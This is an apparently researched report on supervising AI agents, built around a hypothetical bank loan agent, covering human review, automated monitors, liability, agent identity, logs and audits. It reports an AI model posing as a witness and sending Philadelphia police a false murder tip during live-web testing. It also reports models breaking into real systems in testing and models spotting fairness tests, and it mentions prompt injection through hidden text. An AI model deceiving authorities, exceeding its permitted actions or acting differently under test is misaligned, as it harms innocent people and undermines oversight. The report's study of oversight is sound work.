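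The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73 per cent of these agents' actions appeared to have some human involvement. This is probably an overestimate, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabelled those with no human involvement as having some. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, so people seem to be less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

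Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users accept 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

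The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even if real users are several times as careful, they would miss many dangerous commands. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that people tire of constant confirmations, but notes that the check would miss 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

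Users were much more critical when the agent showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. Some of those rejections must reflect users' preferences rather than caution, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention when they make one substantial decision than when they make many small ones.

### What can a bank do instead of checking everything?

A bank can choose among several alternatives to full review, and it will probably need more than one. There is no agreed way to test whether any of them works. NIST's AI standards centre held workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that validated methods are only beginning to appear and that the field lacks trusted standards for methods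 and tools.

The bank could require approval only for actions that are irreversible or involve a lot of money. In Anthropic's data, 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, which would be 16 of the bank's 2,000. But Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and the loan agent sends at least 100 decision letters a day. Five minutes per letter would give an officer time to open the tax return, and reviewing 100 letters at that pace would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, about one full-time job.

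The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide in advance which actions matter. A request for one more document looks minor and reversible, so no officer would see it, even if the agent asked applicants with foreign names far more often. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners often don't know what to monitor, and a bank has no accepted method for showing that it picked the right actions to review.

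Limits on permissions don't depend on anyone's attention. If the agent has no password for customers' accounts, it can't change those accounts, however tired the officer is. These limits are easy to test, because an engineer can instruct the agent to break them and see whether it succeeds. Showing that they are narrow enough is harder, since an agent can wrongly refuse the carpenter without exceeding its permissions. The bank should also prevent people who find the limits annoying from changing them. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission requests or told the tool to stop asking about commands.

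Sampling means checking a random share of the work afterwards. A 5 per cent sample of the bank's 2,000 daily actions is 100 actions, which take 50 minutes to check at 30 seconds each. If the agent makes mistakes in 1 per cent of its actions, the sample will contain no mistakes on 37 per cent of days, although the agent makes about 20 mistakes a day. Over a month of 20 working days, the bank would find about 20 mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

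Sampling is much worse at finding rare, serious harms. If one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, it happens about once every five days, but the sample will catch one only about every 100 days. Sampling also finds mistakes after the letter has gone out. Rao and colleagues describe two further obstacles: there are too few reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and there is no settled way to choose the level of error that should trigger action.

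Automated monitoring can cover every action, as Anthropic's check does, but its usefulness depends on how many false alarms it raises as well as how many mistakes it catches. If a monitor caught 89 per cent of the loan agent's 20 daily mistakes and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of its correct actions, the officer would get about 18 real alerts and 40 false ones a day. With roughly two in three alerts false, she might start dismissing them. The 89 per cent is also optimistic for loan applications, because a misread income is harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

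If the monitor is itself a language model, somebody has to check it too. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to combine human labels with a model's judgements, and Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. They also suggest that how people interact with deployed systems is understudied, although an alert's usefulness depends on how the officer responds to it.

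The last resort is to suspend the agent. If staff need an hour to notice a fault and stop the loan agent, it will have taken about 250 more actions, including sending about a dozen decision letters. An automatic trigger is faster. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The bank could suspend its agent when loan refusals rise far above their usual level, but it would have to choose that threshold itself, and a low one would stop the agent whenever an unusual group of applicants applied.

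Stopping the agent also leaves work unfinished. The carpenter may have sent his tax return an hour earlier and still be waiting for an answer, so the bank can stop the agent safely only if staff can take over his file. The bank can rehearse this by switching the agent off on an ordinary day and measuring how long applicants wait. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it was often unclear what should happen after someone detects an anomaly.

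### Testing the supervisors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with requirements such as documentation and accuracy, which an assessor can check against standards and thresholds. An assessor can use a checklist to confirm that a bank's loan officers have training, authority and a stop button, but the officers could still miss most of the agent's mistakes. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a threshold for oversight is hard to set because nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough" and the result of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and circumstances.

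The bank could measure its officers' performance by adapting Anthropic's experiment. It would add invented applications with known mistakes to their normal queue, make sure no letters went out for them, and count how many mistakes the officers caught. If they caught 60 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. The invented applications would also have to include correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The mistakes would need to resemble the agent's real ones, such as two swapped digits in an income.

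The bank would need a different test for bias. It could give matched applications with different names to different officers, some with the agent's advice and some without, and compare their decisions. This would show whether the officers reduce the agent's bias, pass it on or add their own. Gaudeul and colleagues did something close to this.

The Parliament Magazine's article calls for the AI Act to make tests of human oversight mandatory. Such tests would cost money, and officers who know about them may be more careful than usual, which would make the results somewhat too favourable. A standard should limit the mistakes that remain after review, weighted by how much harm they do, rather than set a minimum catch rate for the officers, because the number that remain also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 18 of the day's 100 applications contain a mistake and the officers catch 60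 per cent, about seven mistaken applications still get through. With a better agent that makes a mistake in one application out of 100, the same officers would let through fewer than one a day.

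## Who answers for the harm an agent does?

If the loan agent wrongly refuses the carpenter, the bank has to explain the refusal to him, even if another company caused the mistake. It is much less certain that anyone will have to compensate him, because the newest liability laws mostly cover other kinds of harm and he may not be able to show what went wrong inside the agent.

Suppose the agent reads the carpenter's income as €14,000 instead of €41,000, and the loan officer approves the refusal without noticing. Being responsible could mean having caused the mistake, having to explain it, or having to pay for the carpenter's loss. A different party may be responsible in each sense. For example, an insurer pays for crashes it did not cause, and an airline has to explain a delay even when a storm caused it.

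### Why can it seem that nobody is responsible?

Large organisations had this difficulty long before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). At the bank, one engineer trained the model, another decided how sharply to scan documents, and a manager set the officer's workload, but none of them wrote the letter.

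Thompson himself objected to concluding that nobody is to blame. He argued that people remain responsible for what they contributed, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or had no real choice, and that other people's contributions don't reduce that responsibility. If the manager raised the officer's quota after being warned that she was missing errors, he is to blame for that, however many engineers also made mistakes. Thompson's answer works less well when everyone acted reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions.

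In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can control it, which requires predicting what it will do. A learning machine follows patterns it acquired from data, so its makers and users can't fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some of its actions to take responsibility for them.

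The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. The bank can't predict which tax returns its agent will misread, but if tests show that the agent misreads 2 per cent, the bank knows that about 100 of its next 5,000 applicants will be affected, and it chose to use the agent anyway. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people's ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to leave no gap. Matthias's argument still has some force when an agent behaves in ways nobody had reason to expect.

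Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A loan officer who approves 300 letters a day could be blamed in the same way.

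The main objection is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators blamed both her inattention and the company's weak safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case supports both Elish and her critics. Whether the loan officer is at fault depends partly on whether she had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake. If she handles 300 letters in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute and a half for each.

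### From the model provider to the loan officer

The table follows the misread income back along the chain. The causes are invented, and several could be true at once.

| Party | Possible contribution | What it may have to explain | Who could claim against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Released an update that reads scanned digits less accurately | The model's abilities and limits, to the software firm | The software firm, under its contract |
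| Software firm | Did not retest the agent after the update | How the agent works and how to oversee it, to the bank | The bank, under its contract, and perhaps applicants |
| Bank | Let the agent's figures into the decision without a second check | The reasons for the refusal, to the carpenter, and its controls, to its supervisor | The carpenter |
| Loan officer | Approved the letter without opening the tax return | What she checked, to the bank | Rarely anyone |

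The carpenter deals only with the bank, so the bank has to get the facts from its suppliers before it can pass them on. If the bank's contract doesn't entitle it to know when the model changes, it may be unable to tell him why the agent misread his return.

If the bank has to compensate applicants, it can try to recover the cost from the software firm, which can try to recover it from the model provider. But software contracts commonly cap what a supplier owes, often at about a year's fees. If the bank pays €200,000 a year for the agent, and a fault costs 2,000 applicants €1,000 each, the bank could owe €2 million but recover only €200,000.

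The officer will rarely pay damages, because in most legal systems an employer is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. She could still lose her job, so Elish's argument is more about blame and careers than damages.

### What have courts decided?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for a trip after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

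The airline had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that its answers were accurate.

Moffatt won because he had relied on a false statement. If the loan agent wrongly told the carpenter that the bank had approved his loan, and he put down a deposit on the van as a result, he could make a similar argument. The argument fits a wrongful refusal less well, because a refusal is a decision rather than false information, and a bank usually has no duty to lend. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

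In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the company that supplied the hiring software rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and got none of them. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's main discrimination claims against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. She reasoned that if employers had handed over the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, it could be liable too, unlike the maker of an ordinary tool such as a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the decision. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action,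 which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates.

If courts applied this reasoning to lending, the software firm could owe the carpenter compensation directly, whatever its contract with the bank. But *Mobley* rests on employment laws. Its age claim also depends on unequal results rather than intent, a kind of claim the US consumer finance regulator no longer recognises in lending.

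Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so a company can no longer use Matthias's gap as a defence there. It can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. The statute doesn't settle how the bank, the software firm and the model provider should divide the damages.

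### The EU's new product rules and the carpenter

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the claim is likely true.

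These rules suit AI fairly well. The maker of a component, which could be a language model, can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to its preamble, financial loss and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. If an agent that controls a boiler starts a fire, the homeowner can claim for the damage to the house. The carpenter lost a loan and the work that depended on it, so he can't claim under the directive.

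A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to him. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the carpenter had shown that the bank breached a relevant duty, a court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach led to the agent's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

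The carpenter can still rely on national contract and negligence law, and on discrimination law if the agent treated him worse because of a protected characteristic. His best claim may be under the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. He would have to prove that the wrong income figure caused the refusal and that the refusal caused his loss, and for that he needs a record of what the agent did.

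### Tying each action to an agent and a principal

A useful record shows which agent acted, for which person or organisation (its principal), and with what permission. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that loses track of these details. To save time, its staff give a purchasing agent an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's authority and changes to suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence is scattered across chats, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

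The habits behind this hypothetical scenario are common. Fisher writes on NIST's cybersecurity blog that people often share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell later whether the person or the agent acted. Companies also give agents long-lived access keys, which anyone who obtains them can use. Fisher recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the user or system that operates it.

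For the loan agent, ordering a credit report could work like this:

1. The bank registers the agent under its own identifier and records the model version and the manager responsible.
2. When the carpenter applies, the bank's authorisation server issues a token, a small signed file that permits one report on one applicant and expires after ten minutes.
3. The agent presents the token to the credit bureau, which checks the signature and refuses any request the token doesn't permit.
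4. The bank and the bureau each record the exchange.

Existing standards support much of this. OAuth 2.0 lets a user delegate limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives pieces of software their own identities. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying a short-lived identity to a signature of the agent's current code and model. The bank could then check whether the agent that refused the carpenter in May was the one its validators had tested in March. If an outside provider runs the model, it would have to cooperate, because only the provider can confirm which model is running.

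The arrangement gets weaker when agents delegate to each other. Suppose the loan agent asks a second agent to order the report. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, on the website of the access-control company Permit.io, explains that the service at the end of the chain often sees only the last agent's credentials, without the limits the original user set. The bureau might then supply a report on the carpenter's wife because the second agent has general permission to order reports. Fisher points to draft specifications that would pass the original limits along the chain and tighten them at each step.

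No single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity*. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking what information an agent's identity should contain. In October Booth and colleagues followed Fisher's post with design tenets for systems that manage agent identities, but these are principles on a blog, and nobody can certify a product against them. The US government also had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August.

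The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to NIST's paper, proposes tying every agent to a verified, unique human without revealing anything else about that person. This would make it harder to run an agent that nobody answers for. It could also create the crumple zone that Elish describes. If the bank registers the loan agent under a junior officer's identity, the record will lead to her, even though she may have had no say over the model, the permissions or her workload.

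### What can a log prove?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists what the log must contain for remote biometric identification, including who verified each result, but it has no such list for credit. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is meant to supply more detail, but until it is finished the bank has to decide what to record.

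Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry groups asked for durable logs that separate what a human intended from what an agent did. If the officer told the agent to "check his finances" and it ordered three credit reports, the log should contain both her instruction and the three orders. Such a log would still leave some of the carpenter's questions unanswered.

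| Question | What the log can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent order the report? | A signed request with the agent's identifier | Whether someone else used its credentials |
| Did it have permission? | The limits in the token | Whether the order was necessary |
| What income did it use? | €14,000, and the page it came from | Whether that is right, until someone checks the return |
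| Did the officer approve the refusal? | Her account and the time | Whether she read the file |
| Why did the agent recommend refusal? | Its written reasoning, if the provider supplies it | Whether those were the real reasons |

A log also depends on the honesty of whoever keeps it, and the bank that keeps this one would be the defendant. Engineers can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry and its code. If someone later changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. This can expose later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start or an action the software never recorded.

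The bank can check whether the misreading caused the refusal by rerunning the application with the correct income, but only if it kept the exact inputs and the provider still offers the same version of the model. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough if the carpenter learns of the mistake a year later. Keeping them longer increases the privacy risk, because they contain applicants' financial details.

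### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave police a false lead in a murder case. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form, posing as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

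The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking so long to report it.

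The false tip fairly clearly happened because Anthropic ran the test on live websites with incomplete instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report, in which the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic had also built the model, designed the test and kept the log, so few parties could be responsible.

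Responsibility is harder to assign in other incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding between it and a testing partner. The misunderstanding had left the test environment connected to the internet, and each organisation could reasonably have thought the other was handling the connection.

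The police tip also comes close to a real responsibility gap. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that you have none. A person who typed the same words could have committed that crime. But nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so probably no human had the knowledge that the offence requires. That gap affects only criminal blame. Anthropic still explained what happened, and it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. There was little to compensate because the police never acted on the tip. If detectives had questioned an innocent man, he might have had a civil claim, and in a California court Anthropic could not have defended itself by blaming the model's autonomy.

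The log showed what the model had sent and when, but nobody found the entry for 72 days. The police had even less information, since nothing in the tip identified the sender as software. An agent identifier would have helped them only if the form had included a field for one. Fisher acknowledges that identifying outside agents is harder than identifying agents inside a company, because organisations that deal with the public have little control over whose agents visit them.

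### Who is responsible inside the provider?

Naming Anthropic as responsible still doesn't identify who among its thousands of people should answer for the harm. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice divides responsibility for systemic (large-scale) risk among four roles. A committee of the board might oversee how the company manages risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A chief risk officer, who doesn't run those activities, supports and monitors those executives. Internal auditors assure the board that the arrangement works.

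A false tip is far too small to be a systemic risk, but the same roles would help identify where the failure occurred. The executive in charge of testing would be responsible for the decision to use live websites. The risk officer should have noticed that nobody was checking the logs, and the auditors should have noticed if the risk officer wasn't monitoring this.

The code also requires providers to give these people enough money, information and computing power to do their jobs, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's October study of the commitment focuses on the division of roles because the Commission thinks that part most needs clarification. Providers must describe the division in their safety frameworks, so a regulator can find out whom to ask, but this gives the carpenter no rights.

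NIST, NSA and CISA also published incident practices the same month, which recommend that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once briefed on the risks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. An executive who has personally approved a restart will find it harder to blame a junior engineer afterwards.

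The police tip would probably count as an incident under these practices, because the definition includes breaches of implicit policies and gives unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example. But if hidden text on the web page had told the model to send the tip, the agencies would have treated the action as "instructed" and looked for the main cause elsewhere. They would treat a loan agent that followed hidden text in a forged tax return the same way, although the applicants would suffer the same harm.

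In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook, apparently this document, leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is partly unfair, since organisations following the practices would set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and one of the ten practices is about coordinating with them. But all ten are voluntary, and none is about compensation. Someone harmed by an agent could report the problem through the channel but would need a lawyer to recover any money.

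## What can an audit or a certificate show?

An auditor can check that an organisation follows sound procedures for building or using AI (a process audit) or test what a particular system does (a behaviour audit).

A bank choosing a loan agent would like both kinds of evidence before the agent harms anyone. Evidence about process will be much easier to get, because certifiers already sell it and published standards describe what to check.

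### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is a set of policies, roles and routines rather than a piece of software. According to SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, an organisation must establish, maintain and keep improving the system. The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) shows that the organisation starts by examining its context, finding out what interested parties need, and deciding which of its activities the system will cover.

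Certification companies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check those companies. DQS, one of the certifiers, describes a two-stage independent audit followed by periodic surveillance. A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules meant to make the certifiers competent and consistent. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the auditors assess the management system, so a certificate does not cover any one person's competence. For the same reason, it does not cover the loan agent.

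EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, is narrower. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for AI system providers in any sector. It follows Article 17 of the AI Act, which lists what a provider's quality management must include. The table draws on a comparison by BSI (2026), a British standards body that also sells certification.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
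|---|---|---|
| Written for | Organisations that provide, develop or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Design and testing | Requirements for the process, with controls the organisation can select | Design, verification and validation of each AI system |
| After release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of the system on the market, and reports of serious incidents |
| Authorities | No specific requirement | Communication with regulators and outside assessors |
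| Presumption of conformity | None | For the Act's article on quality management |

A buyer could easily confuse the two. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act, and its AI Office had pointed out the mismatch by May 2024. European bodies have since adopted the international standard as a European one, EN ISO/IEC 42001, but without the legal effect of a harmonised standard. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise certification to a European AI standard that creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

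The supplier also doesn't need a certificate to benefit from EN 18286. The Act lets the provider of a credit system assess itself, so the software firm behind the loan agent could follow the standard and claim the presumption of conformity without an outside audit. The bank could ask for an independent audit in its contract.

### How a certified firm can run a biased agent

Suppose the software firm's policy is to test the loan agent for bias every quarter. Its staff swap the names on some applications, find a small gap in the results, record it, and have a manager sign a form accepting the risk. An auditor can confirm every step. She may ask why nobody tested whether the agent demands more paperwork from applicants whose customers have Arabic names, but the management standard sets no compulsory tests or maximum gap that she could hold the firm to.

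Explanations have the same weakness. The firm can have a documented procedure for refusal letters, and the auditor can find four specific reasons in each letter she samples. To learn whether those reasons caused the refusals, she would have to change facts in the files and rerun the agent, which is a different kind of audit.

An organisation decides what its management system covers, so its certificate may apply to a product other than the one the bank is buying. The bank should check the scope before relying on the certificate.

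Process audits are still useful. A model update can make a behaviour test out of date, but a firm with a working routine for retesting will test the system again. A firm that keeps records and names an owner for each system is also more likely to find a fault when an applicant complains. EN 18286 addresses behaviour more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 because it calls for validation of each system, but the provider still has to decide what counts as good enough.

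### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require audits of how commercial hiring software treats different groups. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

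For each sex and racial group, the auditor reports an "impact ratio", the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't prove the others broke the law, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, so two companies could use identical software and only the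 one that admits to relying on it this heavily would need an audit.

Employers also have a reason not to publish, since a ratio below 0.8 could lead to a discrimination claim. This may be why 96 per cent of the ratios in the first 13 distinct reports were above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Most ratios could still be 0.8 or higher, because a report may contain thirty ratios, of which only one is low. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

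Many of the figures rest on poor data, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked some applicants' race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, if none of them advanced, to 1.2, if all did. Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could in the worst case be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28 per cent.

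An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies, which may include little or nothing from its own hiring. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. In at least one case, the "applicants" had scores from a random number generator, so the audit could reveal nothing about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces much of this to the rules, which leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

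Enforcement did not make up for these gaps. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The state's auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

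DCWP testified that it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. The low number is weak evidence that employers comply, because most test calls were misrouted and applicants can rarely tell whether a tool rejected them. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

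Without the law, nobody outside these companies would have seen the low ratios. A similar law for lending would work better if it specified in advance which agents it covered, required data from the bank's own applicants, and put every report in one public register. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a register, partly because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

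### How much do 300 clean tests prove?

Suppose an auditor gives the loan agent 300 tax returns and it reads every one correctly. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The auditor can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones.

For n clean trials, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is fairly large. The last column applies the limit to a bank with 100 applications a day.

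| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nine or ten a day |
| 300 | 1% | One a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 100 days |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If only 30 of the 300 returns came from self-employed people like the carpenter, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent for that group, however good the overall result.

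Detecting differences between groups takes even more data. If the agent approves 60 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another, the auditor needs about 1,530 applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. Matched pairs of applications can reduce that number, but they test only whether the agent treats otherwise identical applications alike.

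All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. If the test returns are clean scans and real applicants send photographs, the 1 per cent limit applies only to clean scans. The trials must also be independent. Running 30 returns ten times each produces 300 results, but the auditor has still tested only 30 returns. Finally, the model must stay the same. After an update, the old results still give some reason for optimism, but they no longer support the 95 per cent figure.

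Vohra and Ravikiran found that models can often detect an obvious fairness test, so auditors should also mix their test cases into ordinary work where they can.

### Draft practices for evaluation

Auditors have had little official advice on running such tests. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. It took comments on the draft until 31 March. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

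The draft has three groups of practices. Evaluators first define what they want to learn and choose benchmarks that measure it. They then design the test, run it, keep track of the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results, state the uncertainty, share details and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. An auditor who followed this advice would write that a named version of the loan agent misread two of 300 typed tax returns from one country, rather than that the agent "reads tax returns accurately". She would also publish the returns or explain why she couldn't.

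In a related February publication, AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that generalised linear mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. These statistical models can account for some questions being harder than others.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates too much on what models can do and too little on how reliably they do it. Suppose two loan agents each handle 70 per cent of test files correctly. One always fails on handwritten returns, so the bank can send those to an officer. The other fails on different files each time, so the bank doesn't know which ones to check. Average accuracy doesn't capture this difference.

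Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They measured whether results varied between runs, whether rewording an instruction changed them, whether the agent could predict its own failures, and how much damage the failures did. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability barely improved. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old. Their advice to repeat each task still seems sound for any agent whose answers vary.

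They also found errors in the answer key of a popular customer service benchmark that made some agents look overconfident when they had been right. The bank's auditor should expect the same problem, because whoever determines the correct income on each test return can also misread the return.

Civil rights groups had a different complaint. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations say the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. After trying the draft on language models that recommend houses to buyers, the alliance concluded that the most important decision is the first one, what to measure, and that a well-run test can miss the harms that matter most if evaluators choose badly. It wants NIST to help develop benchmarks for particular fields, including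 lending.

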